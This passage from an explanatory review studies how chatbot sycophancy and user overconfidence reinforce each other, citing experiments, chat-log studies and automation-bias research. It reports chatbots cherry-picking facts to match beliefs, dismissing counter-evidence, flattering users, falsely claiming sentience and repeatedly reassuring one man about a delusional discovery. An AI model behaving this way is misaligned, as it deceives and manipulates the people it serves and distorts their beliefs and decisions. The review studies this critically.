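Evidence that the bot selects can strengthen the loop. If the bot picks sources to match the user's belief, e becomes negative when she leans towards the false view. A loop with a at 0.8 would die out by itself when r is 0.5, but cherry-picked sources that add 0.5 would bring it to 1.3, above the threshold of 1. Ghosh and colleagues find that reliable information can counter a bot that makes things up, but that a bot which cherry-picks true facts is harder to deal with. The manager has the same problem if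 she asks the chatbot to look for evidence on her theory. If she brings it the analyst's result, it might also explain the result away. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence in real conversations.

### Is the bot's sycophancy constant?

The bot in Chandra and colleagues' model responds to what the user says, not to how sure she sounds, so her confidence affects it only by making her voice the favoured view more often. This is an odd way to model a conversation, because a manager who is 80% sure of the price cut doesn't reject it in one message out of five. If she always voiced the view she thought more likely, a truthful bot that always picked the more supportive fact would give her mostly support once her confidence passed 50%, rather than 71%. Real AI models also tend to agree somewhat more with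 users who sound certain, which would strengthen the loop further, so Chandra and colleagues' model may understate the danger in both respects.

Other assumptions exaggerate the effect. The bot draws two new facts in every round, so each reply counts as fresh evidence. A real chatbot with no access to the manager's sales figures would soon run out of new things to say about price competition, and she should give no weight to hearing the same argument a fifth time. The bot's replies also affect one another only through the user's belief, whereas a real chatbot's earlier messages influence its later ones. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that, in real chat logs, the chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest pathway sustaining delusions.

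The sycophancy rate is uncertain. Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues as a rough guide, with rates of 50% to 70% in leading models. Batista and Griffiths report that this study found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2% of cases, but a change from a right answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%. In the simulations, the rate is how often a model picks the most supportive fact regardless of the truth, and neither figure measures that.

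### Would the user keep talking?

The simulated conversations last 100 rounds, and the user loses nothing by continuing. The manager has a business to run and may stop much sooner. If she starts at 50% and stops after three replies, she can't get beyond 77% under these settings. Starting at 70%, she would need ten more supporting replies than opposing ones to pass 99%.

A cost to continuing would therefore prevent many extreme beliefs, but not bad decisions. She needs only four net supporting replies to go from 70% to above 90%, and that may be enough for her to order the discount. If sales stay low after she matches the competitor's price, she will have evidence against her theory that doesn't depend on the chatbot, but she will already have paid for the discount.

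People may also be more willing to continue when the answers agree with them. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 16.1% of participants who got random sequences left without giving a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose sequences fitted their hypothesis. This may be only because random sequences made the task more frustrating. But if users tend to stay longer in conversations that support their beliefs, a loop has more time to develop in those conversations.

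## Has mutual reinforcement been observed in experiments and real conversations?

In a simulation, researchers set how strongly the user and the chatbot influence each other, but with real people they have to measure it. To demonstrate mutual reinforcement fully, they have to show that the person's confidence changes what the AI writes, that the AI's answer changes the person's confidence, and that the cycle repeats, with each round starting where the last one ended. To show that the person ends up overconfident, they also need to know how often the person was right.

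One experiment could test whether people and chatbots reinforce each other's overconfidence. Suppose 200 people answer hard yes-or-no questions with a chatbot's help, discussing each question for ten rounds. In every round they give an answer and a confidence rating, and the chatbot receives no other information about them. It receives the real ratings from 100 people, but for the other 100 it receives someone else's ratings, so their own confidence cannot affect its replies. If confidence rises more in the first group but accuracy does not, feedback is the likely reason.

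Existing experiments mostly test one or two of these steps. Batista and Griffiths came fairly close to testing them all with their number puzzle, but each person saw only two new examples.

### From people to an AI and back to people

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) passed human judgments through an AI and then on to other people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants in total and mainly studied bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction. People can be biased without being confident, so the results are only indirect evidence about overconfidence.

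The main experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53.1% of the time.
2. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgments. On new sets of faces, the network answered "more sad" 65.3% of the time.
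3. Fifty new people did the task, first alone and then with the network. On each set they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs.

People in the third group answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time when working alone. When they worked with the network, their first answers were "more sad" 50.7% of the time in the first block of trials and 61.4% in the sixth and last. They gave these first answers before seeing the network's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias and were not just copying its answers.

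The network exaggerated the bias because it learned from unreliable human judgments, which were right for only 63% of the sets. When Glickman and Sharot trained the network on correct labels with a 3-point bias added, its own bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it labeled every set "more sad". The faces don't help predict random labels, so the network is right most often if it always gives the more common one.

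Glickman and Sharot also ran the experiment with people in place of the network. Fifty people saw the first group's answers and then judged new sets, answering "more sad" 54.8% of the time. Another fifty then saw those answers. In two further versions, the researchers told participants that the network was a person, or that the people were an AI.

| Source of the answers | What the researchers called it | "More sad", first → last block | Gave up own answer when the source disagreed |
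|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% → 61.4% | 33% |
| Network | Person | 50.5% → 55.3% | 17% |
| People | AI | 49.0% → 54.6% | 32% |
| People | Person | No significant change | 11% |

People gave up their own answers for other people's judgments almost three times as often when they believed those judgments came from an AI. Their own bias depended on both the label and the actual source. The human source was much less biased than the network, so there was less bias to learn from it. In the three versions where participants' bias grew, it still ended slightly or well below that of their source. The amplification happened when the network learned from people, and people then took on some of the amplified bias.

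This experiment followed a bias from people to an AI and back to people only once, and those who learned the bias were not those who had supplied it. The network's answers also did not change in response to the third group. To show a bias growing with each cycle, the researchers would have had to retrain the network on the third group's judgments and test it on a fourth group. The experiment is therefore closer to the loops that run through training data than to the manager's conversation, in which the chatbot reacts to her within minutes.

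A second experiment tested only the AI's influence. Participants watched moving dots, estimated what percentage were moving to the right, and rated their confidence. They then saw estimates from three programs: one always correct, one about 25 points too high on average, and one with random errors. The average overestimate among 120 people rose from 0.6 points to 2.7 after they worked with the biased program. When 50 people worked only with that program in a follow-up, their bias averaged 5 points and grew by about one point per block of trials. The correct program reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, so an AI can make people more accurate as well as more biased.

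Glickman and Sharot measured equal effects from the correct and biased programs, but participants thought the correct one had influenced them more. People have little reason to correct for an influence they do not notice.

The paper also describes a feedback loop involving Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, but the experiment tested only the generator's influence on people. When asked for pictures of financial managers, Stable Diffusion produced white men 85% of the time. A hundred people repeatedly picked the person most likely to be a financial manager from six photographs, before and after seeing these pictures. They chose white men 32% of the time before and 38% after, with no such rise in a control group that saw abstract patterns. The participants' choices were never fed back to Stable Diffusion.

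### Chatbots that affirm or challenge a political view

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured certainty directly in three experiments with 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to affirm participants' views on gun control in one group and question them in another, and gave it no instructions in a third. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

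The second experiment switched to GPT-5 and to the topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Across the experiments, people who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more extreme in their views and more certain of them, while those who talked to a disagreeable one became less extreme and less certain.

In the third experiment, some of the sycophantic chatbots gave facts on the participant's side, while others only validated the participant's opinion. One-sided facts accounted for most of the effect on how extreme and certain participants' views were, while validation accounted for how much they enjoyed the conversation. This supports Chandra and colleagues' worry about bots that mislead with true facts. Rathje and colleagues also found that people considered the disagreeable chatbots highly biased but mistook the sycophantic ones for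 unbiased, as the unwarned users in the simulations did.

It is harder to tell whether the extra certainty was overconfidence, because opinions on gun control can't be marked right or wrong, and some of the one-sided facts may have been good reasons to be more certain. The effect on self-image is better evidence of overconfidence. People who had talked to a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to rate themselves better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a brief conversation about immigration with a chatbot instructed to agree gave them little reason to do so.

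In the experiments, participants had only limited influence on the AI. A participant's opinion determined which side a sycophantic chatbot took, but the researchers had set the chatbot in advance to agree, so it would have affirmed a hesitant person too. Because the researchers compared ratings from before and after one short conversation, they could not see whether certainty rose from message to message.

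Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose to talk to them when given the option. This preference could keep a loop going, since people would return to the chatbots that make them more certain.

### Who was right in a personal conflict?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied people's conviction that they had behaved well in a dispute. They first tested how often 11 models endorsed a user's actions. On general requests for advice, the models did so much more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where users describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these users to be in the wrong, but the models affirmed their actions in 51% of cases on average.

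That figure is good evidence that the models disagree with the forum, but weaker evidence of why. Because the forum had voted against every poster in the sample, a model with lenient moral standards would score as badly as one that flatters whoever is asking. A better test would present the same conflict from each person's side and check whether the model backs both.

Three experiments then measured the effect on people. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a live chatbot that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the average difference between the two groups on scales from 1 to 7.

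| | Felt in the right | Willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone (804 people) | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the named source (801 people) | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 | −0.49 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The effect on people's sense of being in the right was about half as large for real conflicts as in the first experiment. One possible reason is that people know far more about their own quarrels than about an invented one, so they rely less on the reply. But the format also changed from a written reply to a conversation, so we can't tell from these experiments whether that is the reason. Even the smallest effect is substantial, corresponding to an average of about 5.2 with the sycophantic chatbot and about 4.2 with the other.

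Neither the reply's tone (warm and human-like or neutral) nor its stated source (a person or an AI) made a significant difference to either judgment, although people trusted the supposed human more. In the faces experiment, by contrast, people deferred to a source much more often when it was called an AI. People may expect a computer to be good at averaging faces without expecting it to be good at judging quarrels, but neither team tested this.

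The most important limitation is the lack of a neutral group. Every participant received either approval or disapproval because, when Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. The one-point gap could therefore mean that the sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced, that the critical one made them less convinced, or both. Rathje and colleagues' before-and-after ratings help separate these explanations because they moved in both directions, although the questions were political.

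It is also unclear who was overconfident. In the imagined conflicts, the community had judged the person to be in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right were moving away from that verdict. In the real conflicts, nobody knows who was right, and some people in the sycophantic group may have deserved the support. The rest may have missed information that might have changed their minds, because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. The manager's chatbot similarly left out other causes of falling sales.

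Participants often called the sycophantic chatbots "objective" or "fair". They also rated the chatbots' replies as better and were 13% more willing to use them again. In the experiment that varied the source, people who thought the adviser was more objective were more strongly affected by its agreement. Of these experiments on the AI's influence on a person, the live chat is probably the closest to ordinary use. But the researchers decided beforehand whether the chatbot would agree and measured conviction only after the last turn, so the experiment cannot show that a participant's growing conviction made the chatbot agree more strongly.

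### Logs from people who reported harm

Real conversations can last for months, far longer than any of these experiments. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The participants came from a survey and from the Human Line Project, an organisation for people with such experiences. About half of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o.

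The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do in a message, and had a Gemini model apply them to the whole collection. To check the model's coding, they coded 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the majority of human coders 78% of the time, so the percentages below are estimates.

| Behaviour | Share of that party's messages |
|---|---|
| User shows delusional thinking | 15.5% |
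| Chatbot gives the user or the user's ideas grand significance | 37.5% |
| Chatbot summarises what the user has written | 36.3% |
| Chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient | 21.2% |
| Chatbot claims that others admire the user | 3.6% |

The paper says in one passage that over 80% of chatbot messages had at least one sycophantic feature, and in another that over 70% did. Both figures need to be read with care because they count the summaries in the table as sycophancy, and good listeners also summarise what people tell them. The grand significance category is more worrying. In one exchange, a user tentatively suggested that an AI's inability to feel stillness "could be a bar to sentience", and the chatbot treated the idea as a discovery, calling it "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy".

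Some of the analysis tracks the order of messages, so it is relevant to the user's influence over the chatbot. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was 2.3 times as likely to misrepresent itself as sentient. Messages from either side that expressed romantic interest were followed by more than twice as much further conversation as other messages.

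These patterns would appear if each side encouraged the other, but they could also have a simpler explanation, which is that messages close together tend to share a topic. In a log that contains both romantic role-play and questions about computer code, romantic messages from the user and the chatbot will cluster in the role-play even if neither affects how far the other goes. The length of the conversations is also ambiguous evidence, because someone absorbed in a romance with a chatbot may both write romantic messages and keep writing.

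Above all, none of the 28 codes records how certain the user was. The logs cover many rounds of conversation, which the experiments lack, and show false beliefs recurring alongside a chatbot's praise. They do not show that a user's confidence rose, say from 60% to 80%, after a reply, or that the chatbot became firmer as the user did. *The Dynamics of Delusion* also found that a chatbot's earlier replies strongly influenced its later ones. If a chatbot builds mainly on its own replies, a conversation can become more extreme with less input from the user than a mutual loop would require.

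### Allan Brooks and the formula

The case of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from near Toronto, shows most of the parts of a mutual reinforcement loop. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in the *New York Times* in August 2025 that he spent about 300 hours over three weeks talking with ChatGPT, starting with a question about the number pi. ChatGPT praised his ideas as groundbreaking, and he came to believe that he had found a mathematical formula that could bring down the internet. He had no history of mental illness, and he asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, but it reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after he described it to Google's Gemini, which told him that it was very unlikely to be real.

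Brooks tried to check his belief, but he asked the chatbot that had helped him form it, so its fiftieth reassurance gave him little more evidence than its first. Gemini had not been part of the earlier conversation, so its answer depended much less on what he and ChatGPT had already said. An account of one man cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's replies from that of his own hopes, but it shows someone asking for contrary evidence and failing to get it.

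### What such cases cannot show

Researchers and journalists learn of cases like these because something went wrong. The chat-log researchers also excluded logs with no sign of delusion so, as expected, all 19 users expressed delusional ideas. This result doesn't show how common such ideas are among chatbot users.

The logs also cannot establish what caused the delusions. A chatbot's flattery may turn an odd idea into a fixed belief, but someone already developing a delusion may also seek out a chatbot, talk to it for hundreds of hours, and steer it towards the subject. In either case, the log would be full of false beliefs and praise. People included technology in their delusions long before chatbots existed. A 1919 psychiatric paper describes patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know what the users believed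 before their first message, and to compare them with similar people who used a less agreeable chatbot or none.

That comparison would also help show what would have happened without the AI, since the logs contain only the conversations that took place. Some of the 19 might have found the same encouragement in an online forum, and others might have dropped the idea after a friend doubted it.

To estimate how often harm occurs, researchers need conversations that weren't selected for being harmful. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which makes Claude, used an automated system to rate about 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for exchanges that could lead users to distorted beliefs, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions they would not otherwise have chosen. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort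 users' beliefs.

The system analyzed only the text, so this rate measures how often conversations were risky, not how many people came to believe something false. One user may also account for many of the conversations, and rates for other companies' chatbots may differ. Still, at this rate, conversations like those in the 19 logs are rare in ordinary use, though a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 of them daily.

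Extreme cases are rare, but that is weak evidence about how often people become somewhat too sure. A system like Anthropic's would probably miss the manager's exchange with her chatbot, because it contains no claims of cosmic discovery or sentience. To count cases like hers, researchers would need to ask users how confident they were before and after the conversation, and find out later whether they had been right.

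## Why do people fail to check AI output?

The manager could have tested her theory before she ordered the discount. If the price cut was the main cause, sales should have fallen most in the shops nearest the competitor, which she could have checked in her own records. The result would not have depended on what she or the chatbot already believed. Research on why people skip such independent checks is older than chatbots, and much of it began with studies of pilots.

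### Automation bias in the cockpit

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias in the 1990s, as computers took over more of the monitoring of aircraft systems. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people rely on automated cues instead of looking for information themselves and make two kinds of error as a result. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system did not report it. In an error of commission, someone follows a wrong instruction from the system without checking it against other information.

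In one early experiment, pilots received a false automated alert to shut down an engine, and all of them shut it down. Yet in an interview, the same pilots insisted that they would respond to such an alert by reducing the engine's power to idle, not by shutting it down. People's accounts of their own checking can therefore be unreliable.

The frequency of each error varies widely between studies. One aviation study found a 55% rate of omission errors and no commission errors, while two others found that commission errors were more common. In one study of pilots, having a second crew member in the cockpit made no difference to automation bias. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that people relied less on an automated aid, and made fewer commission errors, when they were held accountable for their accuracy.

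The manager made both errors. She ordered the discount based on the chatbot's answer, and she never looked at the checkout page because the chatbot had not mentioned it. The omission is harder to prevent, because she could have verified every sentence of the reply and still not found the broken page.

### Attention, workload and past reliability

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey argue that automation bias overlaps with complacency, which means monitoring a system poorly because one assumes it works. They attribute both largely to how people divide their attention. Complacency is most common when operators also have manual tasks to do, because they attend to those instead of monitoring the automated one.

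People's experience with a system affects how much their attention drops. If an aid works well for a long time, its users tend to develop what Parasuraman and Manzey call "learned carelessness". A failure lowers their trust, which recovers slowly. Complacency is much weaker when a system's reliability varies over time than when it stays constant. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor training easily removes it. In a 2005 simulation, for example, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them of conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the device failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer of them noticed a conflict than when they did the task manually.

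Checking less often can be sensible. If a tool is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 checks find nothing wrong, and the time could go to other work. But to decide how often to check, people need a fair idea of how often the tool is wrong. An air-traffic controller will usually find out that a warning device has failed, but the manager may never learn that her diagnosis was wrong, and she will then take the chatbot's mistake for another good answer. Learned carelessness could therefore develop even with a chatbot that is not especially reliable, as long as its errors stay hidden.

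### Why did people stop saying "I don't know"?

Someone who cannot check an answer can still decline to give one because they do not know enough. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when an AI is available. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always leave the answer blank or write that they did not know.

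The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so that the AI, a language model called Step 3.5 Flash, would usually make up an answer. In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about 10% of requests. In later experiments, the researchers randomly showed one of three recorded answers to each question. Participants chose whether to ask for this advice, except in the last experiment, where it appeared automatically.

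The last three experiments also varied whether money was at stake. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows how often people suspended judgment.

| Experiment | People | No money at stake: without AI → with AI | Money at stake: without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI | 314 | 36% → 6% | – |
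| 1b: replication with recorded answers | 310 | 44% → 3% | – |
| 2: confidence ratings added | 812 | 17% → 1% | 21% → 2% |
| 3: reminders of the payments | 843 | 32% → 2% | 41% → 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically | 853 | 35% → 1% | 39% → 7% |

People declined between a sixth and almost half of the questions without AI, but answered nearly all of them with it. In the second experiment, people may have declined fewer questions without AI because the confidence ratings could have encouraged them to guess, so Marcoccia and colleagues left the ratings out afterwards.

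People also got fewer answers right with AI. Across the last three experiments, those with no money at stake were right 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. In the second experiment, the average fell from about 1.7 right answers out of six to 0.6. Attempting more questions cannot fully explain this, because extra guesses don't reduce the number of right answers. Some people must have replaced answers they knew, or could have worked out, with the AI's wrong ones.

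They seem to have done little more than copy the AI. One of its 18 recorded answers was acceptable, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green. Another, that some uniforms were white with blue trim, was partly right because the accepted answer was "white". Someone who copied every answer would have scored about 6%, or 11% if the researchers also accepted the one about uniforms. Participants scored 7% when the advice appeared automatically and no money was at stake.

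#### Confidence without accuracy

In the second experiment, people rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after each question. These ratings are treated as probabilities in the last column of the table.

| | Average confidence | Answers right | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI, no money | 29.6 | 28% | 2 |
| With AI, no money | 75.9 | 10% | 66 |
| Without AI, money at stake | 37.7 | 33% | 4 |
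| With AI, money at stake | 73.5 | 17% | 56 |

People who worked alone were close to calibrated on average. The averages include questions that people declined to answer, but that explains little of the difference. Even if everyone who declined had reported zero confidence, people without AI and with no money at stake would have had an average confidence of only about 36 on the questions they answered.

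Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond, though they leave the mechanism open. The confidence ratings allow a simpler explanation, that the threshold stayed the same and people's confidence rose above it. With equal rewards and penalties of 10 cents, answering is worthwhile for anyone more than 50% likely to be right, so someone who is 73.5% sure should answer. On this explanation, the mistake is being too confident, not deciding to answer. Reminding people that they may decline will do little if they believe the answer.

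They also point out that people usually give advice too little weight, moving only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, whereas their participants gave it too much. But in most experiments on advice, people commit to their own estimate first. Here, many participants may have had no idea what Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway* before they saw the AI's answer.

#### What money changed

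The researchers predicted that incentives would make people decline to answer more often, but that the effect would be smaller when AI was available. The results did not support this. Where incentives made people decline more often, the increase was a few percentage points, with or without AI. In the third experiment, it was 9 points without AI and 6 points with it.

Incentives did more for accuracy. They raised the share of right answers among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in all three experiments. People also consulted the AI less often in the two experiments where they had the choice. In the third experiment, for example, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3. But people with AI still did badly under these payments. Based on the third experiment's averages, they would have lost about 36 cents each over the six questions, compared with about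 3 cents for people without AI.

#### Questions built to defeat the AI

The experiments do not show that access to AI makes people less accurate in general, because the researchers chose a model and questions it would get wrong. When they put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the question about Monica's vehicle wrong but often answered the others correctly. Participants did not know which model they were using, so some trust was reasonable if they were used to chatbots that handle film trivia well. A person with a better model would have gained by copying its answers.

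The design is useful for studying how people behave when the AI is wrong, and participants gave little sign of noticing its errors. It is less useful for studying checking, because the researchers did not record whether anyone looked for the answer elsewhere. The AI's prerecorded answers also could not change with a participant's confidence, so the experiments cover only the AI's influence on the person.

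### Following an answer that one could check by thinking

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used puzzles whose answers people can check by reasoning alone, unlike the colour of a uniform. They adapted seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which an obvious answer is wrong. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents.

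In the first experiment, 359 people answered such questions, 121 of them alone and 238 with the option of consulting a chatbot running GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the obvious but wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. Participants with the chatbot opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions.

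| | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Alone | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

When participants consulted the chatbot, they followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong answers 80% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using it to help them reason.

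The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people who worked alone got 54% of the questions wrong, so many participants would have made the same mistake without it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14 points overall, but that includes questions where participants never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those questions, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the rest. So it probably caused the error in about a quarter of the cases where people consulted it and it was wrong. In most of the others, it seems to have confirmed a mistake they would have made anyway, which is closer to what happened to the manager.

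Shaw and Nave also infer surrender only from participants' answers. Participants answered each question once, after any consultation, so someone who thought hard and found the chatbot's explanation convincing counts the same as someone who copied its answer without reading the explanation.

Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong. Accuracy also rose, from about 46% to 51%, assuming right and wrong advice were equally common. Overconfidence therefore grew from roughly 20 points to 26, a much smaller increase than in the film experiment. In the third experiment, which asked for confidence after each question, people were about as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, so they could not have used their confidence to tell when the chatbot needed checking.

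#### Time pressure, money and feedback

The second experiment gave about half of its 485 participants only 30 seconds per question. These participants followed wrong advice 72% of the time, compared with 75% for those without a time limit. If a heavy workload makes people check less, the time limit should have raised that figure. But participants who rejected wrong advice were less likely to find the right answer themselves when they were under time pressure. On this task, time pressure seems to have reduced people's ability to correct the chatbot more than their willingness to disagree with it.

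In the third experiment, 238 of 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately after each question whether they had been right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

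The experiment cannot separate the effects of money and feedback because the same people received both. Feedback may account for much of the effect, since it showed people that the chatbot was often wrong. This would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's view that people adjust their checking to the reliability they experience. Money without feedback had a weaker effect in the film experiments, but participants there also couldn't work out the answer by reasoning. Even with both money and feedback, people accepted more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers.

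### Physicians with training in AI

Even professionals working in their own field can be misled by AI errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Trust or Verify?*, planned a randomised trial of automation bias among physicians. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each assessed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received suggestions without errors, while the other received suggestions into which the researchers had inserted clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, and those who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

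The result shows that a 20-hour course does not make physicians immune to wrong advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped. The size of the harm is also hard to judge because the comparison is with perfect advice. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, accuracy was almost 40 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but only 14 points lower than with no advice. The rest of the gap came from right advice improving accuracy. Some of the difference between the groups of physicians may likewise come from help that only one group got.

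A physician also has more information to check AI advice against than a person answering film trivia. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (Van Zyl, 2026) describes errors of commission in clinical work as following wrong AI advice despite having clinical information that contradicts it. A written case contains such information, so the trial, unlike the film questions, tested whether people use evidence they already have.

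### Do confident users check less?

Whether confidence makes people check less depends on what they are confident about. Trust in the AI seems to reduce checking. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow its wrong answers. Shaw and Nave suggest that people's confidence in their own reasoning also matters, but they did not test this.

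*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers about how they used AI in their jobs and how confident they were in the AI and in themselves. Those more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those more confident in themselves reported more. This seems to be good news for the manager, who is sure of herself.

The survey's result calls for caution because it relies on people's own accounts of how critically they thought. The pilots who shut down the engine also gave a flattering account of how they would act. Someone who overrates her abilities may also overrate her critical thinking, which would produce the same correlation even if she did no additional checking.

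The other reason is that confidence in one's ability to do a task differs from confidence in a particular answer. A manager who is confident that she reads sales figures well may check them more, because she knows how and expects to learn something, but if she is already sure that the price cut is to blame, she has less reason to look. The worry about mutual reinforcement is mainly about confidence in the answer.

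People's reliance on AI also varies with their experience of it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from an AI or a human. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, which then levelled off among the most experienced. If this pattern holds for chatbots, a short introduction to AI could make some people rely on it too much before further experience makes them more careful. But the study compared different people rather than following the same people as they learned, so the most experienced may have been more careful to begin with.

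### Why agreement removes the reason to check

Trusting an AI conflicts with trusting oneself only when the AI and the person disagree. The chatbot agreed with the manager, so nothing prompted her to look at the figures. If it had blamed the checkout page instead, and she trusted it about as much as she trusted herself, the disagreement would have given her a good reason to look.

A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose that acting on the wrong diagnosis costs her $10,000 and that a check, which always finds the real cause, costs $1,500. Checking is worthwhile if

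(1 − confidence) × $10,000 > $1,500

that is, if she is less than 85% confident. At 70%, the expected loss from acting without a check is $3,000, so she should check. After the chatbot agrees, she is 90% confident, the expected loss falls to $1,000, and the check no longer seems worth its price. She is reasoning correctly from a confidence she should not have. If the chatbot was only echoing her, she should still be at 70%, and she should still check.

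Many people probably follow a cruder rule and check only when they and the AI disagree. How well this works depends on how independent the AI's answer is from theirs. The next table again assumes a yes-or-no question that the manager gets right 70% of the time and an independent adviser gets right 80% of the time.

| How the adviser answers | Cases where they disagree, so she checks | Cases where she is wrong and does not check |
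|---|---|---|
| Always on his own judgment | 38% | 6% |
| Echoes her half the time | 19% | 18% |
| Always echoes her | 0% | 30% |

Suppose a person checks only the decisions on which she and her adviser disagree. If the adviser is independent, she catches most of her mistakes, because she misses one only when they are both wrong. If the adviser echoes her half the time, she misses three times as many. She also has fewer disagreements to resolve, so the decisions feel easier. A sycophantic chatbot therefore raises her confidence and also removes disagreements that would have shown her which decisions to check.

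Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach describe a similar finding from research on algorithms in public administration. As Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected, people in their study followed an algorithm selectively. They showed no general automation bias, but they followed the algorithm's negative assessments more often when the person concerned belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence, meaning that people tend to accept an algorithm's advice when it matches what they already believe.

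Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach followed this up with 260 people who selected job applicants with the help of an algorithm's scores, which for some participants were biased against certain applicants. When asked directly, about 60% of these participants had not noticed the bias, and people with more negative attitudes towards those applicants were more likely to miss it. This would be expected if people look more closely at advice that surprises them, but the correlation does not show that agreement caused them to miss the bias. Participants still changed more of the biased scores than the unbiased ones, so at least some of them corrected individual scores that looked wrong.

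People also lose the chance to disagree with the AI if they consult it before they have their own view. Van Zyl warns that clinicians who turn to AI suggestions too early may stop forming their own diagnostic hypotheses. The manager had a hypothesis before she opened the chat, but she put it in her question, which made the chatbot less likely to give a different answer.

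## Do people and AI systems decide better together than apart?

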